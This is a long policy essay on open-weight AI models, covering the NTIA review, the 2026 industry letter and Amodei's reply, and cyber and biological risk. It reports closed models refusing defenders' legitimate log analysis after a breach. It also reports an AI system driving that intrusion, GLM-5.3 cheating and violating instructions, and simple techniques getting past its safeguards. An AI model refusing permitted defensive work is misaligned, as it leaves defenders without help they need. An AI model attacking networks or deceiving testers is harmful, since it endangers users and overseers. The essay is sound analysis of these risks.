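The Open Source Initiative relied most on the history of open source. Its reply to NTIA credited the success of open source software to a clear definition that removed barriers to using, studying, changing and sharing programs, and called this "highly relevant" to AI. It cited a Harvard estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. It repeated the old argument against restricting fields of use, but wanted AI to be free of such limits "to the greatest degree practical", a qualification that the Open Source Definition does not contain. It also admitted an "ongoing tension" between openness and safety.

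The economic comparison holds fairly well for the spread of finished models. By December 2023, people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times, according to Meta figures cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The comparison with open source software is weaker on security. The Center for Democracy & Technology quoted a version of Raymond's line that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and cited his essay, so his argument had reached the government. But the group conceded that the argument might fail for AI, because weights are unreadable, harmful behaviour is harder to locate than an error in a program, and malicious users will keep the unpatched version.

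Withers reached nearly the same conclusion from the other side of the debate. He wrote that publishing ordinary source code helps protect a program's users from attack, whereas a powerful model may also be dangerous because of what its users do with it. An advocate of openness and a security analyst agreed on where the comparison between software and models fails, and disagreed mainly about what the government should do in the meantime.

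Some benefits of scrutiny do carry over to AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology described a study in which GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the death penalty for defendants whose statements were in African American English. The researchers could run their full set of tests on other models but not on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not reveal enough of the model's calculations. Other researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION, a dataset that many developers used, and they could do so only because it was public. Open weights alone would not have made that discovery possible, so it supports the software freedom movement's demand for training data.

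### The encryption dispute

Several respondents preferred a different precedent, the 1990s dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. American export rules then treated strong encryption much like a weapon, and putting the source code online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, sued for the right to publish encryption programs. In 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

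Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and their co-signatories cited the episode to argue against broad export controls on weights. They wrote that the old rules had held back international online commerce because they applied to early web browsers, and that courts might find controls on weights unconstitutional. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, also urged officials to learn from the dispute, predicting that restrictions on open models would slow innovation without reducing the risk. Even the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called past attempts to control open software a cautionary tale.

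The legal precedent is uncertain. In Junger's case, an appeals court held that the American constitution's protection of free speech covers source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody reads billions of weights that way, so a judge could decide that weights are closer to a machine than to a text. The court sent Junger's case back to a lower court without striking down the rules. Bernstein won a similar ruling, but the judges withdrew it when they agreed to rehear his case, as acknowledged in a footnote to the joint letter.

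For enforcement, the encryption precedent applies better to model weights that are already public than to those that are not. Encryption programs are short, and in the 1990s programmers abroad could write their own. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a government can find them before they publish anything. Once the weights are public, they are as hard to contain as encryption was. A control on American companies also achieves little if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted officials to check for such alternatives before imposing any control.

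The failure of the encryption controls is a good reason to doubt that broad controls on software work, but it doesn't show how dangerous a particular model is. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and officials feared that criminals and spies would use it to hide. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would endanger people who had never used it.

### NTIA's conclusion

In July 2024 the agency published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, which could include restricting access to some models.

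NTIA adopted the openness side's idea of marginal risk and made it stricter. It counted a risk from open weights only if that risk was greater than the risk from each of three things: closed weights, other technologies, and weights already in circulation. The reason for the last condition is that no policy can recall what people have downloaded. But the condition can let risk build up step by step, as in the example above, and NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

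NTIA found the evidence inconclusive and proposed no immediate limits, so developers could keep publishing weights. In practice, this put the burden of proof on those who favoured restrictions, as the openness side wanted, though the safety side did get a commitment to continued monitoring.

NTIA recognized that if the government waited for evidence, proof of a serious risk might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released, because most research examines models that are already public. As a partial remedy, it suggested monitoring the leading closed models, since open models tend to match them within months or years. This would give the government some warning, provided it acted quickly.

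The report also covered less than its title suggests. Biden's order concerned very large models, and NTIA acknowledged that many capable models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which put them out of scope. Evo, the DNA model that worried the biosecurity specialists, has 7 billion parameters. However, NTIA recommended considering biological design tools of any size if they were capable enough.

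### The companies' letter of July 2026

Two years later the argument had moved from a consultation to open letters. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) shows that more than 270 had signed by 3 August.

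The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data and systems. They accepted that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders against cyberattacks needed models as capable as the attackers', and that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. They asked the government to pay for computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

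| Signatories | What they mainly sell or do | When they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell | Chips and computers | At the start |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and business software | At the start |
| Meta | Advertising | At the start |
| Hugging Face | Hosting for models and datasets | At the start |
| Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | AI models | At the start |
| Palantir, ServiceNow, Replit | Software that uses AI models | At the start |
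| CrowdStrike | Protection against hackers | At the start |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Investment in start-ups | At the start |
| Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Support for open source projects; the Firefox browser | At the start |
| Amazon, Google | Cloud computing and advertising, among much else | Later |
| OpenAI | Access to its own models, most of them closed | Later |
| EleutherAI, Nous Research, Prime Intellect | Open research; decentralised training and related services | Later |

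Most of the companies sell complements to AI models or build products on them, so they gain when good models are cheap. CrowdStrike sells the kind of defence the letter recommends. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but they do mean that the 270 names do not represent 270 independent judgements.

OpenAI's signature is the most surprising, since the company sells access to closed models. Signing was still consistent with what it told NTIA in 2024, that the best American AI industry would include both open releases and closed services. But the letter puts much less emphasis on testing than OpenAI's earlier comment did, and it omits OpenAI's warning that if a future model posed severe risks, society might need stronger defences before anyone published the weights.

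A company's signature also doesn't establish that its employees agree. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the automation of AI research.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and keeps their weights private, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after it appeared. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using them would shield AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments.

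| The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| The government should not prohibit open weights | Agrees |
| Open weights widen access to AI | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| They give customers more control | Agrees |
| Nobody can control weights after release | Agrees, and thinks this may make open models riskier than closed ones |
| Targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with the misuse of distillation | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on large-scale operations |
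| Openness helps people develop safeguards | Rejects this as a general rule |
| Wide access helps defenders | Rejects the idea that it must help them more than attackers |
| Policymakers should avoid premature restrictions | Wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

Amodei slightly overstated the two claims he rejected. He objected that open weights do not "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or "necessarily" favour defenders. The signatories had written that safety "may depend" on letting more people test models, and had not compared the gains to defenders with the gains to attackers. But they gave no way to tell when attackers would gain more, and the policy they recommended makes sense only if attackers would rarely gain more.

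The two sides were also thinking of different attacks. The signatories discussed cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly. Amodei feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. The letter does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although the openness submissions of 2024 had addressed the evidence on both. A policymaker could accept the letter's argument about hackers and still share Amodei's fear about viruses.

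They agree that open weights should not be banned as a category, but this agreement is narrower than it sounds. Amodei wants models judged by test results, regardless of who made them or how they are released. But filters and monitoring are dependable only while a model stays on its developer's servers. If regulators took that into account, a very capable model might pass a test as a closed service and fail the same test as an open release. Amodei mentions research, some of it Anthropic's own, on training methods that might make open weights safer, which could prevent this outcome.

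Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its proposals. Besides testing, Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to deter companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. Both measures would hold back Chinese developers whose free models compete with Claude. He says he worries that an authoritarian government might otherwise gain permanent military superiority or use AI to repress its own people, and that he would be just as worried if China kept its weights secret.

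Amodei's account of distillation also shows how quickly the forecasts of 2024 went out of date. MIRI had estimated that open models were about two years behind the leading closed ones, and Withers had expected rising costs and secrecy to widen the gap. Amodei now thought distillation could bring Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, within a few months of American ones. If he was right, NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning would give the government much less time than it might have expected.

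### What the letter leaves out

The letter's signatories begin their history with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s. The campaigners of that decade were Stallman and his colleagues, well before "open source" was a common term. The signatories don't mention them or free software.

The letter also leaves out much of what the open source and commons movements wanted. The signatories describe open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", which is close to the four freedoms but omits the right to share copies. The signatories do not mention licences, so Meta could sign in July and, without contradicting the letter, publish Muse Spark Open in October under a licence with a revenue threshold and a list of forbidden uses. They ask the government to invest in shared datasets but do not offer to publish the data behind their own models.

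The signatories also leave out copyleft, and their promise that organisations can "own that value" when they build on open weights runs against its spirit. They keep one part of Stallman's case, the wish to run a program on one's own machines without depending on its supplier. But they want this mostly for businesses and public institutions and present it as a source of American strength, whereas the free software movement claimed its freedoms for every user in every country.

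The position of the 2026 signatories differs just as sharply from the letter that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology organised in 2024. The signatories of that letter argued that open models help journalists, regulators and researchers check whether AI systems respect civil rights, privacy and workers' rights. They asked for policy based on "clear evidence of marginal risks", which careful testing before release might provide. The 2026 signatories do not mention civil rights, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm that has already happened, it is a poor standard, because nobody can reverse the release of an open model.

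Of the 23 organisations that signed in 2024, only Mozilla and EleutherAI appear on the August 2026 list. The Open Source Initiative, Creative Commons and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are among those missing. The list is mostly companies, and Microsoft may never have asked the missing organisations to sign.

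## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

The companies behind the July 2026 letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei replied that wide access does not necessarily favour defenders. Their dispute goes back to Eric Raymond's claim that if enough people read the code of ordinary software, they will find almost any bug. Two famous security failures show how far that claim holds.

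### Many eyes on ordinary code

Publishing source code can help defenders because a fix is easy to copy. Suppose a million servers run the same program and someone reading its code notices a way to break in. The reader tells the maintainers, who write a fix, and every server whose owner installs it is safe from that attack. Attackers can study the code too, but a flaw they find is much less useful to them once an honest reader has reported it. This assumes that honest readers are checking the code and that owners install the fix.

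Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. A computer could check that a connection was still open by sending OpenSSL a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys.

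The faulty code reached users in March 2012, after another developer had reviewed it, and nobody reported the error for two years. Then a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found it, and OpenSSL published a patch on 7 April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that 24% to 55% of popular secure websites had been vulnerable. They saw attacks begin within a day of the announcement. Most large sites installed the patch quickly, but about 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months later.

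Many people could have read OpenSSL's code, but few had a reason to. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. Several of those companies began paying for its upkeep afterwards.

In February and March 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in new versions of xz Utils, a set of file compression tools included in nearly every version of Linux. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key take over affected machines. Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project since 2021, and its tired sole maintainer had eventually shared control. Much of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and the instruction that activated it was missing from the public repository, where most people would read the code.

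Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and reported it on 29 March, before it had reached most working systems. Distributors withdrew the affected versions within days. Freund could find the cause because the code was open, but the slow login had alerted him to the problem, not a reading of the code. Openness had also helped the attacker get in, since anyone may volunteer to work on such a project.

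### What changes with weights

Freund could not have done the same with a language model. Nobody can read a model's weights and point to the part that makes it give dangerous advice. A developer can train a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous behaviour will keep the old one, and the developer cannot recall their copies.

The many-eyes argument also changes when people apply it to AI. Raymond's readers looked for flaws in the published program itself. Companies that say open weights help defenders mostly mean that people can use a published model to find flaws in other software. This can be true even though people can't read the weights, but attackers can use the model in the same way. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how much the model adds to what attackers could already do, and on how quickly each side can act on what it finds.

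### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for working out a release's marginal risk. Take the example of a criminal who wants to break into a company's network:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here a criminal uses an open model to search the company's software for flaws.
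2. Work out how serious the threat is without open models. Criminals already have scanning tools and can hire experts.
3. Describe the existing defences. The company can run the same tools and reward outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the danger, compared with closed models and older technology.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added danger, for instance by running the model on their own software first.
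6. State the assumptions, such as how capable the next model will be.

Kapoor and colleagues then used the steps to assess earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. They concluded that the research was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models. Many studies showed that a model could do something harmful but didn't compare this with what people could already do. The evidence was clearer for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image models had made these much cheaper to produce and defences were poor.

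The finding that earlier warnings lacked support doesn't show that the risks were small. An answer to the fourth step also goes out of date with each new model, so the developer has to estimate what attackers will be able to do with the weights after modifying them.

OpenAI attempted such an estimate before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into practice systems.

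In both fields the altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology it was slightly ahead of other open-weight models, though on most tests an existing open model came close to it without such training. OpenAI asked outside specialists to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11.

This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, and OpenAI could have cancelled the release if the results had been bad. But the result depends on how well the testers trained the model in 2025, and attackers can use methods invented later. A few weeks before the release, OpenAI had also begun treating one of its newer closed products as reaching the "High" level in biology, so the model that passed the test was already behind the most capable ones.

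### A test of timing

The delay before open models catch up with closed ones can be useful. A developer with a new closed model can let trusted defenders use it first, so that they can prepare before attackers get anything similar. Early access protects people only if the remedy takes less time than open models need to catch up:

time to spare = L − (F + P + I)

Here L is the lag between closed and open models, F is the time defenders need to find a problem, P is the time to prepare a remedy, and I is the time until most people have the remedy. If the result is negative, attackers get the ability first.

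The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated L for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 separate tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

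The other test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would be harder. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February.

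The figures below apply AISI's range to three remedies. The times for the two software patches are invented, and the time for the vaccine comes from the covid-19 pandemic.

| Remedy | Time needed | Open models 4 months behind | Open models 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for a browser that updates itself | 2 months | 2 months to spare | 5 months to spare |
| Patch for hospital machines that staff must update by hand | 12 months | 8 months late | 5 months late |
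| Vaccine developed as fast as the first one for covid-19 | 11 months | 7 months late | 4 months late |

The two months for the browser patch are made up of one month to find the flaw, two weeks to write the patch and two weeks for most users to receive it. The vaccine figure runs from January 2020, when scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, to early December, when Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, though most of the world waited much longer for a dose.

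AISI warns that its results cover only hacking, so the lag in biology may be different. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. None of these lags would be long enough for the vaccine.

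The vaccine example also overstates the defenders' advantage, because it assumes they know which disease to prepare for. A software company can use a new model to find the same flaws an attacker would find, but a vaccine developer can't start on a pathogen nobody has made yet. Early access would still help with general preparation, such as better screening of DNA orders, faster ways to make vaccines, and air filters that work against any airborne germ. Most of these take years to put in place, so a lag of a few more months would make little difference.

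### GLM-5.3 and the end of a head start

A real case for the software half of this test came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Their head start lasted between four and five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which could also build complete attacks and whose weights anyone could download.

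Z.ai had taken some care, first giving selected security partners access in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it had also deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai held the weights back for safety testing and had improved the model's programming and agent skills solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same with the GLM-5.2 weights. That possibility makes a worst-case study like OpenAI's worth doing but very hard to do well.

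Z.ai's own results, which Baptista and Chen reported, suggest that GLM-5.3 might help defenders more than attackers. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Defenders can often repair a flaw without building the full, working attack that an attacker needs.

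Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from the model.

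The comparison with Claude is weaker evidence about open weights than it seems. Stronger safeguards would have stopped more casual attackers, but even if GLM-5.3 had passed Anthropic's test perfectly, a skilled attacker with the weights could probably have removed them. The figures also describe what attackers could do, and Fasano and colleagues said little about actual attacks.

Anthropic profits when customers distrust free rivals. The programmer who writes the blog jyn.dev raised this motive but still thought the company was right. The programmer had already warned that anyone could get cheap models capable of dangerous hacking. Independent tests support the technical findings. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions.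 Defenders who use the model would therefore need to check its work.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI explain that a software patch reveals the flaw it fixes, which attackers can then exploit against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Security specialists call the delay between a patch's publication and its installation the patch gap. It is especially awkward for open source projects, which often publish a fix in their code before they send it to users.

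Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the public security fixes for the Firefox browser and asked it to build an attack before users received them. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have copied files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page. Each one cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

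Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If a programmer publishes a correction the day after an update, users wait six days for it, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have an attack ready in two. Defenders' months of head start do not help here, because even when they find a flaw early, they still have to publish the correction at some point. Finding more flaws therefore means publishing more corrections that attackers can learn from. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep corrections private until they can ship them, and ship them faster.

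The experiment has limits. It cost more than $100,000 to set up, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about the same amount again. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

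Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of unusual harm. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software, named Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written a few weeks after his original argument, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He pointed out that a flaw in Firefox does no harm until somebody plants a web page that uses it and gets people to visit. He also admitted that "fine" was a poor word for a costly change in how the whole industry works.

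Lambert was right that some predictions of disaster had been too strong, but a month or two is a short time to judge by. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not know for months that someone has broken in. Defenders with good models would also find and report more old flaws, so a rise in reported flaws need not mean that attackers are winning. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe, who had led Meta's work on AI security, discussed why AI had so far favoured defenders and how governments will train open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons.

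In June, before GLM-5.3 appeared, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, the useful question for hacking is how to repair vulnerable software faster. This reasoning applies to abilities that are already public, not to everything the next closed model can do.

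### When closed models refused to help

Defenders who cannot get help from closed models have the clearest need for open ones. Hugging Face could not get that help in July 2026, when an AI system broke into part of its network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran its own code when the company's machines processed it. The intruder then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend. One of Hugging Face's own AI tools, which sorts security alerts, helped detect the break-in.

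The staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the material was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

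Fortune (2026) later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work. It also reported that OpenAI's own models, one of them not yet released, had driven the intrusion. Keeping weights private therefore did not prevent the attack, and an open model helped with the cleanup.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). The administration was partly responsible for that impairment. In June it had blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking, which gave developers a strong reason to refuse any request that looked like an attack.

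Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it, and said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. The company's business is hosting open models, so this restraint makes its account more credible.

The incident is good evidence that open weights help defenders, but it does not show that developers should publish their most capable models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was several months behind the best closed models. Anthropic also offers vetted organisations a version of its model without the safeguards against hacking. A company that had arranged access in advance would have avoided the refusals, but its data would not have stayed in-house. Small organisations are less likely to pass a vetting process or to know that they need one, so they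 gain the most from a model they can download, if they can afford the hardware and have someone who can use the model.

Cheaper models also help both sides, since the same budget lets a hospital check its software more often or a criminal attack more hospitals. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about $85 with comparable closed models, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

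### Leaving knowledge out of a model

Because a vaccine cannot arrive in time, developers of open models have looked for ways to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the weights. Training a finished model to refuse questions about it leaves the knowledge in place, so others can recover it. Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford instead removed that knowledge from the training data.

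In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered the text. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a small AI model to select which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

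The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous topics but did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

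This is the most encouraging result so far for people who want both openness and safety, but the protection has a major weakness. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the question, so a model connected to a search engine might look up what it had never learned. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless biology left in its training data. An attacker with good data and more patience could also keep training the model, much as an outsider added viral data back to Evo.

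Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data would be much less useful against hacking than against biological attacks. A model that has never learned how software fails cannot repair it, so a developer who removed that knowledge would take it from defenders too. Very few people who use a language model to study biology need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so removing that knowledge would hinder fewer legitimate users.

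### Evidence that would settle the question

For hacking, researchers could learn most by measuring, after each open release, how long attackers take to exploit a newly patched flaw and how long users take to install the patch. If break-ins through flaws that already had patches rose sharply after releases such as GLM-5.3, attackers would be gaining more than defenders. If such break-ins stayed level while developers cleared their backlog of old flaws, and small organisations did as well as large ones, the companies behind the July letter would have been right. Investigators should also report which models attackers used. This is difficult when attackers run a model on their own machines, and Hugging Face did not know at first which models had attacked it. Even partial figures would help to separate the effect of open weights from that of AI in general.

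Nobody can responsibly wait for the same kind of evidence about biology, because a single successful attack might cause a pandemic. The best substitute is a controlled trial in a real laboratory, in which people without training attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a pathogen. Some would have only the internet, some a closed model with its safeguards, and some the best open model after experts had removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it for the work. The groups would have to be larger than those in the early studies by RAND and OpenAI, which were too small to reveal a moderate effect, and researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improve. Researchers can no longer answer the question with written tests, since AISI reports that models already outperform experts with doctorates on some of its chemistry and biology tasks.

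If novices with the open model did no better than the others, biological risk would be little reason to withhold its weights. If they did much better, a developer would need to show that filtering works on a model of that size, even when the model can search the web. Governments could measure their side of the timing test by running drills with a harmless germ and recording how many months would pass before most people were protected.

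## Whether open weights spread control

Companies that release weights also argue that doing so keeps power over AI from being concentrated in a few hands, and this claim doesn't depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more. The claim is hard to test because "power" can mean the ability to use a model, modify it, train one from scratch, or decide what kinds of model anyone builds.

| Ability | What it takes besides the weights | Who has it after an open release |
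|---|---|---|
| Use | A computer that can run the model, or a company that hosts it | Anyone who can pay for the computing |
| Modification | Some data, some skill and a modest amount of computing | Many firms, universities and hobbyists |
| Training | Data, code, expert staff and usually thousands of chips | Much the same developers as before |
| Deciding what is built | Money for training, and authority over the people who do it | Those developers' managers and investors |

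*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* uses the term "infrastructural power" for control over what becomes open, when, and on what conditions. Even in open systems, most of this power stays with the developers, who choose the training data and the values to train into the model. For example, a publisher in Nairobi could download a model and fine-tune it to write better Swahili. If the developer then left most Swahili text out of the next model to make room for computer code, the publisher could keep the old model but could not reverse the decision.

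### What stays with a few firms

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) makes the best-known argument that openness leaves concentrated power in place. David Widder was then at Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker leads the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, and Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They had noticed that many of the companies open AI was supposed to threaten were the loudest in calling for open source AI to be exempt from regulation.

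Widder and colleagues accept that an open system lets outsiders examine, reuse and build on it, but deny that this lets them compete with its developer, because the other resources they would need remain scarce. Stability AI and the makers of Falcon trained their models on Amazon's cloud. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer but ran the finished model on Amazon's machines. Stanford's Alpaca chatbot was cheap to fine-tune, but it went offline partly because hosting it for the public was too expensive.

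Training also takes a great deal of human work. OpenAI hired low-paid workers in Kenya through a contractor, Sama, to read and label disturbing text so that its models would learn to avoid producing it. Companies publish little about this labour, and Widder and colleagues point out that critics rarely count this as a lack of openness.

They also argue that a company can gain influence by giving its technology away. Meta released PyTorch, a set of programming tools that became the usual way to build AI models. Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that this made it easier for Meta to fit outside developers' work into its own products. After the LLaMA leak, a Google engineer wrote in an internal memo that Meta had obtained "an entire planet's worth of free labor", because so many people were improving software designed around its model.

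They conclude that openness is necessary for a fairer AI industry but not sufficient. A 2024 version in *Nature*, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that powerful organisations try to shape policy both by praising open AI as good for democracy and by warning that it is dangerous.

The argument holds up well for training but less well for running a model, which Widder and colleagues thought would almost always require a cloud service from one of a few large companies. In August 2026, Mozilla looked at which models fit on which hardware and compared their scores on an index that combines many tests. The best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leading model, and the best that runs on a single GPU scored 23 points below. An organisation that can accept a weaker model can now do without the large clouds, though it still depends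 on a chip supplier.

### What Linux changed

Open source software has a longer record on this question. In internal memos from 1998, Microsoft executives called it a "short-term revenue and platform threat". Around the turn of the century, IBM committed $1 billion to Linux, largely to take business from Microsoft and the makers of commercial Unix systems. The plan worked on servers, where Linux displaced most commercial versions of Unix and Microsoft never gained the hold it had on desktop computers. Linux made little difference on desktops.

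Control then moved to other parts of the business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft became the largest sellers of rented computing, and most of the machines they rent out run Linux. A customer can move a Linux program from one cloud to another fairly easily, but it is much harder to leave the databases and other services that each company has built around Linux.

The makers of MongoDB, a popular open source database, accused the cloud companies of "capturing all the value". In 2018 they adopted a licence that requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code for the whole service. The Open Source Initiative does not accept this condition as open source. Amazon released a proprietary substitute a few months after the licence change.

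Android, Google's phone system, is also built on Linux. Anyone may copy its core code, but most customers want a phone with the app store that Google controls. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2022 that Google and Apple effectively shared the market between them, and the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for restricting competition through Android.

Widder and colleagues take these cases as evidence that large companies capture the benefits of openness, but the cases also support a more favourable reading. Amazon and Google were young companies when they adopted Linux, and without it they might have paid Microsoft or a Unix maker for every server. As James Boyle argued about openly licensed material, the fair comparison is with a world where everything is proprietary. Linux freed companies from depending on those operating system vendors and made it cheaper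 to start a technology company, but some of the companies that benefited went on to dominate other markets.

Open weights are likely to spread control less than Linux did. Outsiders can rarely afford to train a model's successor, so the model's developer keeps a kind of control that no company had over Linux.

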